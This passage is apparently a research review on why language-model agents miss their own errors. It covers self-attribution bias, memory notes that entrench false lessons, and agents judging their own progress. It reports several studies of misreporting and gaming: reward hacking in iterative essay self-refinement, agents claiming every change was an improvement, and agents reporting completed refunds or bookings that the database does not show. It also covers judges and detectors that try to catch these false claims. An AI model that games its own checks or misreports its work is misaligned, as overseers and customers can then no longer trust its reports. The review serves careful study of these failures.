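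*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies in which judges preferred answers from models in their own family and from models that behaved similarly. Authorship can't explain this preference, because the judges didn't write those answers. A simpler explanation is that similar models have similar gaps in their knowledge, so they accept each other's mistakes as correct.

### Which explanation fits the results?

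Each of the main explanations makes a different prediction about when a model will miss an error.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Main result against it as a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training contains few examples of correction | Training on corrections or prompting a check should help | Self-attribution bias persists with more reasoning |
| Models respond to message roles | Moving any text into the model's turn should have the same effect, whoever wrote it | Another model's patch often produces little bias there |
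| Models trust familiar text | A model should overrate its own text wherever it appears | Models judge their own patches well in a new conversation |
| The reviewer shares the writer's gaps in knowledge | Moving the error should make no difference | Models correct many planted errors once they are in a user's message |

The evidence for the training explanation is strong when the model has the knowledge it needs. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "No" in training examples. The median example in five ordinary instruction sets contained none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are also much longer, which probably accounts for some of this difference.

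In the stronger test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 traces that contained corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the planted mathematics errors, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking. But the blind-spot rate compares this accuracy with accuracy on errors in users' messages, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same test, so part of the improvement in the rate came from that decline.

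This seems to conflict with the finding by Kumar and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues that imitating corrections did little to help models fix their own mistakes. But planted errors are often ones a model can already recognise. Training can teach it to look for them without giving it the knowledge to fix the mistakes it makes itself.

Tsui also found direct evidence that message roles matter. For each error, he compared Llama's internal activity when the error was in the user's message with its activity when the error was in its own reply. He used the average difference as a direction representing the role. Shifting the activity along this direction towards the user's side raised accuracy on the planted mathematics errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. This was still well below the 65.2% the model reached when the error was in a user's message.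 "Wait" barely changed the activity along this direction, so it must work mostly in another way. Tsui ran these tests on only two small models.

Tsui placed errors written by others in the models' replies, and the models missed them, so the blind spot doesn't require familiarity. Familiarity alone doesn't produce self-attribution bias either, because models rated their own patches accurately in a new conversation. The bias was usually strongest when the model had written the work and the work also appeared in its own turn. A model may recognise its work only when the conversation suggests that it wrote it, though no one has tested this directly.

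Shared gaps in knowledge probably explain most of the failures to catch real errors in Tsui's data, since the three small models missed about nine in ten of these errors even when they appeared in a user's message. But such gaps can't explain the loss of accuracy in the patch ratings, because the same model judged the same patches almost perfectly when they appeared in another position. The balance between these causes may differ in larger models, which Tsui didn't test on their own real errors.

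### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. At each step t, a model has an internal state hₜ, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in one state affects the next. The product of these matrices, F, describes how a small change at the start evolves over the whole text.

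The theory depends on the spectral radius of F, written ρ, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of F makes any disturbance die away. If ρ is above 1, at least one kind of disturbance grows. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own error then grows until the model can no longer detect it. They also claim that a word such as "Wait", with strength κ between 0 and 1, restores correction exactly when:

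κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The threshold fails in the cases it is meant to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ = 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of about −0.13. Every possible κ is above that, so any word should restore correction. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is at least 1, but they explain why "Wait" works using ρ = 0.95, where their own theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also contradicts itself, first deriving that κ must be below the threshold and then concluding that κ must be above it.

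The theory also treats an error in a user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance that the model generated. Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text, so this difference can't explain the results of Tsui's experiment. Petrova and Vejsiu claim to recover Li's hypothesis about error depth, but they define depth as an error's position in a text, while Li used it to mean how strongly an error resists correction.

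The reported experiments don't resolve these problems. The main results give a blind-spot rate of 64.5% without any intervention, supposedly across four models, but another table lists rates of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% for those models, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for 14 different models. The theory therefore adds little evidence about the cause of the blind spot.

### Is "rationalisation" the right word?

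Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias with commitment bias, which leads people to keep investing in a failing plan because they started it. People also show choice-supportive bias, which leads them to attribute better qualities to an option after choosing it. According to *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), researchers have found that language models show this bias in two ways, by inventing favourable details about an option they chose and by rating its neutral features too highly.

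Rationalisation is a narrower idea. A person who rationalises a choice makes up reasons to defend it, often to avoid the discomfort of having been wrong. The invented details resemble this behaviour, but they don't show that the model has a comparable motive. Khullar and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each correctness rating but didn't analyse the explanations. Their results therefore can't show whether a model made excuses for its patch before rating it highly, or gave the high rating first and then produced an explanation to match.

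An earlier answer can also affect a model when there is nothing obvious to defend. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured the effect on its answer to a different question. The answer shifted even though no one had asked the model to be consistent. Removing a related pattern from the models' internal activity left at most 14% of the effect, and in 18 of 19 models it hardly changed the ability to predict text. This looks more like an influence carried over from earlier text than a deliberate defence of it.

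"Commitment bias" is a reasonable name if it means only that producing an answer changes how a model later judges it. "Rationalisation" is an analogy, because it also implies a particular reason for the change, and these experiments didn't test that reason. Moving the work into a new conversation could help whichever description is right. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this remedy but doesn't directly measure whether the blind spot disappears.

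## What happens when agents re-read lessons they wrote themselves?

An agent usually writes its notes in one conversation and reads them in a later one. This might make it more critical of them, since models judge their own work better in a new conversation. But developers give agents notes to act on, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling Qwen to trust a memory block made it adopt most of the false claims in it. Whether a false note persists then depends on what the agent does after reading it.

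### How a false lesson protects itself

Du identifies self-reinforcing error as the central risk of reflective memory. For example, an agent might call a web service, get an error, and note that the service always returns errors with a certain parameter. It then avoids that call, so it never gathers evidence that the note is wrong.

An agent can ban even a mostly reliable call this way. If a call fails at random one time in ten, an agent that bans it after the first failure has an 88% chance of doing so within 20 calls (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the agent then finds a slower way to do the task, each success will make the ban look sensible.

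A false lesson that recommends an action is easier to discover than one that forbids an action. An agent that notes "this call always works" will keep making the call and eventually get an error. False prohibitions therefore tend to last longer, and lessons from failed attempts often forbid something.

Du also warns about over-generalization, in which an agent applies a lesson from one situation to another where it doesn't hold. Both problems get worse the longer an agent runs, since one note can influence thousands of decisions over several weeks.

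Du discusses letting notes expire as one remedy. In the example, the agent would then try the call again and probably succeed. Another remedy is to make the agent cite the episodes behind each note, such as three failures of the same service. This would stop it from banning a call after one error, but an unlucky agent would still eventually collect three failures, so it would also have to count successes.

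### Notes that stop changing

A false note can also persist when the agent sees evidence against it. In the mug-cooling task, the agent kept writing notes about a tomato even though the simulator restated the task every time. Dixit and colleagues found this case in public logs of a Reflexion agent that attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld up to 15 times each and wrote at least one note on 50 of them.

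To find memories that had stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues defined a reflection repetition rate (RRR):

RRR = notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note / all notes after the first

A note counts as a near-copy if a text-comparison program scores its similarity to an earlier note at 0.85 or higher. The repetition rate is the share of notes after the first that are near-copies, so an agent that writes five notes, three of them near-copies, has a rate of 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or more, and 16 of the 50 memories met this condition. Tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others. This doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because an agent that keeps failing a hard task also has more chances to repeat itself.

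The errors in the notes were a bigger problem than the repetition. None of the 121 notes in the 16 frozen memories named the object the task was about. In some tasks, including the mug-cooling one, the agent replaced both the object and its destination. In others, it changed only the object. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, borrowing a psychology term for mistaking something imagined for something observed. They don't establish how the tomato got into the agent's notes.

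Checking whether a note names the right object is a crude test, because a note can be useful without naming the object, and one that does name it may still give the wrong reason for the failure.

### Did the notes cause the failures?

With its memory wiped, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try and still failed the other 14. Both tasks it solved involved examining an object under a lamp. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the agent's notes had harmed it only on those two tasks, and that the other 14 were too hard for it whatever its notes contained.

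Even in the two clear cases, the notes may not be the only cause of failure. A Reflexion agent has no notes on its first attempt, so notes can't explain why it failed that attempt in the original run but passed in the rerun. The evidence of harm is that it kept failing once it had notes, but an updated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo or some other difference between the runs could also have contributed.

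The conclusion about the other 14 is less certain. According to the paper, the agent had solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts using its original notes. But the paper's table gives solving times below ten for 12 of them, and the times for all 16 add up to 121, which matches the number of notes. If the table is right, the agent had solved ten of the 14 supposedly impossible tasks while it still had its notes. Then either the notes helped despite naming the wrong object, or something else changed between the runs.

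### Does specific feedback lead to better notes?

Dixit and colleagues blame false notes on pass/fail feedback, which shows that an attempt failed but not which step went wrong. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs:

| Task | Feedback | Memories counted as frozen |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotPotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
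| HumanEval | Results of unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The HotPotQA figure doesn't belong in this comparison because it counts questions the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The agent's HotPotQA notes were rarely near-copies. The other tasks differ in many ways besides feedback, and the HumanEval figure is based on four programs. But the WebShop notes fit the explanation. Of 218 notes in frozen memories, 56% described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying the size, colour or price requirement the agent had missed.

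The proposed remedy is a more direct test in which a small program reads the log after a failed attempt and lists every action that got the reply "Nothing happens", along with any action the agent repeated in a loop. The agent then has to write its note from this list without adding its own interpretation.

On the 16 household tasks, this raised the share of notes that named the right object from zero to 86% (134 of 156). The average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also stated the task, including its object, just above the list of failures, so the rise in correct names isn't surprising. The agent solved three tasks, one more than with no memory. In the extra task, it had kept following a search route from a different room layout. Once the list included the action that had failed, it looked for another lamp and succeeded. With a simpler remedy, in which the agent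 had to quote the failed step itself, it solved only the two tasks it could also solve without memory.

For HumanEval, the program extracted the failing test and the error message. The agent solved two of the four problems with frozen memories before the change and two afterwards, gaining one and losing another. Dixit and colleagues attribute the loss to the new prompt disrupting a working strategy. The agent solved the gained problem before writing any notes, so better notes can't explain the gain. On the two problems where it wrote notes, the repetition rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The average across all four still fell, because the two problems without notes counted as zero.

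The main runs all used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the household tasks with the newer GPT-4o-mini and ordinary Reflexion, all 142 notes named the right object, but the agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks. Its repetition rate was 0.53. It also wrote numbered plans in its notes and then tried to execute the text of the plans as actions, doing so in nine consecutive attempts at one task.

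### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

Reflexion keeps a few notes about one task. Many newer systems keep lessons from many tasks in a shared store, which the model rewrites as it gains experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting improves these lessons.

Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 then revisited them one at a time, updating its lessons after each with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen to about 53%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the results that is roughly the share solved.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the puzzles together, its accuracy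 stayed at 100%.

The starting figure of 100% is flattering, because some of those first solutions may have been lucky. In ten repeats, the model averaged 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% when it saw all the puzzles together. A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, again with ten runs:

| Lessons available | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
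|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, GPT-5.4's average accuracy had hardly changed, but it could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles in any run. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons came from correct solutions, yet they made some puzzles much easier for the model and others impossible. This looks like entrenchment, because the model had failed those 11 puzzles only occasionally before and now failed them every time.

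In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote its lessons for 20 rounds, and its average test score fell from 7.45 after the first round to −8.66 after the last. The lessons give an idea of what goes wrong. By the tenth round, a lesson about testing whether objects conduct electricity included the detail that conductive objects might belong in the green box, which was useful only in tasks with the same boxes. In other ScienceWorld runs, some lessons were too vague to use, such as that making a mixture may require the correct ingredients.

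Zhang and colleagues identify several causes. The model combines experiences from tasks that don't belong together, or it drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. When its experience comes from a narrow set of tasks, it learns their details and fails on simple variations. Removing a few words can make a correct lesson wrong. For example, if a lesson no longer distinguishes between moving an object and cleaning it as well, its instructions for moving the object become wrong for tasks that require both.

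To find out which part of the update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons. These are the results after 400 steps, with one puzzle per update:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use no memory | 38.6% |
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
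| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Read the raw solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that rewriting was the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the usual variation between runs of the default system. Allowing deletion added another 14 points, and hiding the old lessons added 20. The larger problem seems to have been that the model read its old lessons while writing new ones, so an early mistake could influence hundreds of later updates.

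Hiding old lessons didn't help when the model saw eight puzzles per update. After 100 steps, accuracy was 52% with the lessons hidden and 60% with them visible. After 200 steps, it was 56% with them hidden and 58% with them visible. Mistakes had fewer updates through which to spread, and seeing the old lessons may have helped the model decide where new material belonged. Hiding them also kept the model from noticing duplicates, and the store of lessons eventually became too large for the context window. Deleting lessons is more practical, and it improved final accuracy at both update sizes when the model had to update every time.

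Even hidden lessons did worse than raw solutions, so the model must have lost useful information when it first summarised the solutions. Raw records also did well on ordinary agent tasks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with records of past attempts, compared with 58% to 79% for three systems that turn experience into lessons. But lessons did best in two of the seven combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues compared, both on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and an agent can't keep adding raw records to its context forever.

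Stronger models didn't avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete it, and tested four models on the ARC-AGI puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Highest accuracy with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
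| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the highest of several measurements exaggerates it slightly. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its accuracy without memory, although the paper describes every model as falling to that level or below. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished less accurate than they were without memory.

### How an error can pass from a rule to a record and back

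Raw records are safer than lessons if they describe what happened accurately. But an agent may have behaved as it did because it was following a false rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such an error could return after someone deletes the rule:

1. The agent stores a false rule.
2. It follows the rule in a later task, and the record of that attempt contains the mistaken actions.
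3. Someone deletes the rule but keeps the record.
4. The agent looks for lessons in its records and writes the same rule again.

They call this error reproduction. In the web service example, the agent's records might show ten successful tasks in which it avoided the service. An agent looking for patterns in these records could reasonably conclude that avoiding the service works, even after its original note is gone.

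The evidence that this happens is only an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But some rules may look harmful because the agent retrieves them mainly on hard tasks, and rules it later derives from those tasks could look harmful for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause, and they don't report how many rules were in each group.

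The paper's evidence on what an agent should store is stronger. It comes from tests of three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The agents practised for ten rounds and then attempted tasks they had not practised on.

| Memory | Average success across nine combinations |
|---|---|
| None (ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning and actions) | 40.6% |
| Stored rules | 49.0% |
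| Stored rules and records | 49.3% |
| Reflexion | 52.9% |
| Stored records | 53.5% |
| Stored records with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Stored rules did worse than stored records in seven of the nine combinations and better by about a point or less in the other two. The last row shows anti-persistence, Wang and colleagues' own method. For each task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or uses them to write advice for that task. Afterwards, it discards any advice and keeps the new record.

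Four further tests used the same method but stored the advice for later tasks. Success rates fell in all four, by 3.3 to 28 points. The largest fall was for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it reached with no memory. These results show that storing advice can do harm, but they don't show that the stored advice passed on earlier errors, since advice written for one task may be wrong for another.

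### Linking each lesson to its evidence

An agent can use both short lessons and full records. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a diagnosis of the attempt it came from and to the complete record. The agent reads all the lessons at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the linked evidence if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or came from a failed attempt, or if an action fails.

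When a lesson wrongly forbids an action, an agent may never try the action and discover the mistake, but records of past attempts can provide the missing evidence. In PlanCraft, a test based on crafting items in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that worked, while another lesson recommended it. The agent opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked and rejected the ban. An agent that had the same lessons without the records followed the ban and failed.

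Lee and colleagues measure two effects of memory that resemble the correction and corruption rates. Gain is the share of tasks an agent fails without memory but solves with it. Regression is the share it solves without memory but fails with it. They averaged the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash over eight sets of tasks:

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% when run again |
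| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| The same lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The agent failed 9.7% of previously solved tasks when it retried them without memory, so some regression is due to chance. Lessons reduced these failures even without links. Three earlier systems for storing lessons scored between 80.3 and 81.7, and their regression rates were similar to the chance rate or higher.

The links don't explain all of the 3.2-point advantage over lessons alone. WikiTrace also gives its agent different instructions, and on three of the benchmarks that agent did better than the lessons-only agent even in attempts where it opened no records. It reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those attempts, so the instructions may have made it more selective. The records seem to have helped most when an action failed and the agent needed a specific fact. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 17.3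 points higher than lessons alone.

To see why memory sometimes hurts performance, Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved all three times without memory. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the failed attempts with successful ones and attributed 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the lesson was wrong, and in another 41 it was correct but didn't apply to the task. In most of the rest, the agent misused a valid lesson or overlooked a better one. These labels depend on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause of a failure.

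The WikiTrace experiments show that links help an agent reject a false lesson while it works. The agent's memory stayed fixed after the practice tasks ended, so the experiments didn't test whether links stop false lessons from accumulating over months of updates.

### When notes help and when they entrench errors

Agents usually do better with stored notes than without them. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, Reflexion beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations, although one margin was only 0.3 points. Stored rules did worse than stored records on average, but even they beat having no memory every time. The main exception was ExpeL, which distils experience into rules that apply across tasks. It did worse than no memory in three combinations and lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

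Notes can help despite their mistakes, partly because a good rule may help more than a bad one hurts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write matching sets of correct and incorrect rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks solved with correct rules and about one fewer with incorrect rules. But the experiment measured only the immediate effect, and a self-protecting lesson does most of its damage later.

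Checking rules before storing them can help too, but the benefit depends on what other advice the agent has. When GPT-5.5 decided which rules to store, the success rate with stored rules on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved rules to the agent that wrote temporary advice, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that pass a check can still be less useful than advice written for the task.

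On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, Lee and colleagues found that lessons from failed attempts raised scores more than lessons from successful ones, and that using both raised them most. But without links, lessons from failures alone also produced the most regression, over 9% on each test. With links, regression fell to 7.1% on PlanCraft and 8.9% on ScienceWorld. A pass/fail result doesn't show which action caused a failure, so the agent has to guess what to avoid.

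An agent's notes are therefore most likely to help when they record something the agent observed, such as an object's location or the exact action that failed, and the agent can still check the original record. They are most likely to entrench an error when the agent turns a guess about a failure into a general rule and then stops doing anything that could prove the rule wrong.

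## Can an agent tell whether its own long task is making progress?

On a long task, an agent has to judge its progress many times. An agent improving a web page, for example, makes a change, decides whether it helped, and builds on the result. If it wrongly decides that a harmful change helped, the next change starts from a worse page. It may also stop before the task is finished, leaving any remaining errors in place.

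Many long tasks have no correct answer, so testing an agent's judgement requires a separate measure of quality. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used human readers for this. They took 23 college application essays and had a model revise each one over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, then rewrote the essay. They ran this process with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then with GPT-4 in both.

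They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each version using the judge's criteria. Nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so a reader couldn't favour a version because it came later. A copy of the model with no access to the conversation also scored each version.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores were rising again by the later rounds. Pan and colleagues call this divergence reward hacking, because the loop raises a score meant to represent quality without raising quality itself.

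They suggest that the judge and the author made the same mistakes because they were the same model. But the fresh copy was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the readers', so the conversation must have contributed, much as it does in self-attribution bias. The gap was clear when GPT-3.5's judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds. When one could see more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per condition, the study could have missed a smaller one.

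### Three ways of deciding whether to keep a change

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi tested agents on a task with a measurable result, editing a web app's sign-up pages to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors and calculated their chance of signing up from four features: whether the page had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took, and how long the text was. The program reused the same simulated visitors after every change, so a difference in sign-ups couldn't be due to luck.

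A gate is the step in a loop that decides whether to keep a proposed change or roll it back. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- **The agent's own verdict.** The loop kept a change if the agent had edited the files and given a reason why the edit would help.
- **A stronger model.** This judge read all the files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject a change without good evidence, and they warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
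- **Measured sign-ups.** The loop kept a change only if more simulated visitors signed up.

Each gate had three runs of six cycles, making 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but 30 of its changes (56%) did nothing or reduced sign-ups. By coincidence, each gate faced ten of these bad changes and eight good ones. Converted to counts, the results were as follows:

| Gate | Bad changes kept | Good changes rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
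|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

(Sign-ups are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.)

The agent's own verdict was always positive, so it couldn't be used to decide which changes to keep. The stronger model did somewhat better, but it still accepted 40% of the harmful or useless changes and rejected 38% of the improvements. Making it stricter would probably have reduced the wrong acceptances but increased the wrong rejections.

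The judge's explanations sounded reasonable. It approved a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make the page clearer, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. It also rejected two rewrites that would have raised sign-ups by 15 and 16, because they seemed to have broken some links. The files showed the judge that a page had grown, but not how much the extra size would matter to visitors.

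### One run, cycle by cycle

In the first run that relied on the agent's own verdict, the page improved for three cycles and then got worse for three.

| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before sign-up | 47 |
| 2 | Wrote a new headline and added a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other users above the button | 98 |
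| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | 91 |

The agent's log showed six improvements in a row. The first changes that came to mind worked because the original page had obvious faults. Once those faults were gone, the agent moved on to common marketing techniques that sounded just as sensible but didn't help.

The final page still attracted almost three times as many sign-ups as the original, so the loop was worth running. But the agent judged each change after cycle 3 to be an improvement, so it had no reason to return to that better version, and its errors became entrenched as it built on them.

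### What happened when the goal was visible in the files

Park and Choi then gave the same agent and gates a control task whose success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Its score was the number of these requirements it met, and every gate had the list.

On this task, the stronger model kept every change that met another requirement and rejected every change that didn't, such as rewording a page that already met all five. When the agent judged its own changes, it still accepted all of them, and half achieved nothing. The agent could have checked its work against the list of requirements, but this gate didn't require it to.

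The contrast suggests the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information about visitors. A more intelligent judge with the same files might know more about web design, but it would still have to guess how these visitors would respond. But the control task was also much easier, since the judge only had to count a few items. A closer comparison would have kept the original task and given the judge the formula for calculating sign-ups.

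Park and Choi also tested which part of the measured gate helped. The gate normally accepts or rejects each change and shows the agent how many sign-ups the page received. When they removed the sign-up counts and returned only the decision, the final result averaged 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 with the counts, and the individual runs overlapped widely. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rolling back bad changes, although three runs are too few to rule out some benefit from the counts.

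### How far can we trust the sign-up experiment?

This was a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and three runs per gate. The original plan counted a kept change as an error only if it left sign-ups exactly the same. By that definition, all three gates had an error rate of zero on the first task, because every bad change they kept had reduced sign-ups. Park and Choi therefore revised their main measure to count harmful changes too, which is clearly more sensible, and they disclosed the revision. But they hadn't frozen their plan before the experiment, so it offers less protection against choices made after seeing the results.

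The measured gate used the same sign-up counts that the researchers used to decide which changes were good. It couldn't make a mistake, so its perfect score isn't a finding either. Real sign-ups vary by chance and may take weeks to arrive, so a gate that relied on them would make errors. Whether it still helped would depend on how often it kept harmful changes and rejected useful ones.

The simulated visitors also made some marketing techniques look worse than they might be. The formula left out any trust a testimonial might build, so adding one could affect sign-ups only through the length and size of the page. Park and Choi respond that plausible ideas often fail on real websites too. By some reports, about two-thirds of ideas that experts consider promising don't improve the measured result in controlled experiments. This supports their general claim, but the 56% figure depends on the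 formula they chose.

Finally, the agent could raise the metric by removing email verification. In one run, this raised sign-ups by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts. This counts as a judge error in the experiment, though many site owners would agree with the judge. The rise from 95 to 104 in the run above also came from removing a verification step. An outside measurement prevents an agent from mistaking its own opinion for progress, but the agent can still optimize the wrong metric.

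Park and Choi designed the experiment after observing a live consumer web service that agents had run for about six weeks. The agents' loop counted a cycle as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the business. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agents noticed that nothing was improving, but analysing the lack of progress also counted as success. After a separate program began checking for real results, the agents switched from analysing to releasing changes. This is a single anonymous case, and the definition of success changed at the same time as the checker, so we can't tell which made the difference.

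### When agents report success after failing

In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent couldn't see the sign-up counts when it claimed an improvement. Agents also make false claims about things they could have checked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of either.

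Most of Advani's data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The data covered 9,876 attempts by eight model families, and 1,730 of those attempts failed. A text search sorted the failures by whether the agent's last message claimed success or admitted a problem. People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5%. The rest of the data came from older models on AppWorld, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes.

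| Setting | Failed attempts | Agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

These figures are shares of failures, so they make an agent's claims of success look less reliable than they were. In tau2-bench, the agent reported success in 616 failed runs, and 8,146 runs succeeded. If it also reported success in every run that succeeded, about 7% of its claims of success were false. The AppWorld figure leaves out two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

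Telecom may have done better because the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was solved. If the customer's phone still doesn't work, the agent finds out before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, and it differs from the other two in many ways.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the cases Advani inspected, it used this reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

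Five models then read the records and tried to identify the false successes. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a full description of the correct outcome didn't help. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident. This complicates Park and Choi's explanation, because these judges failed even when given useful evidence. Checking a page against five requirements is much simpler than working out from a long conversation what a database should contain.

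A simple program that looked for telltale words and phrases did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But about half the attempts it flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it moved from airline tasks to retail tasks or vice versa.

### Do newer models know how far they have got?

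In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents to report their progress throughout the telecom tasks from tau2-bench. They told the agents to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They then compared each label with the actual state of the task.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct midway | Correct after finishing |
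|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

(Astra's figures ignore extra formatting that made its labels unreadable to the original scoring program.)

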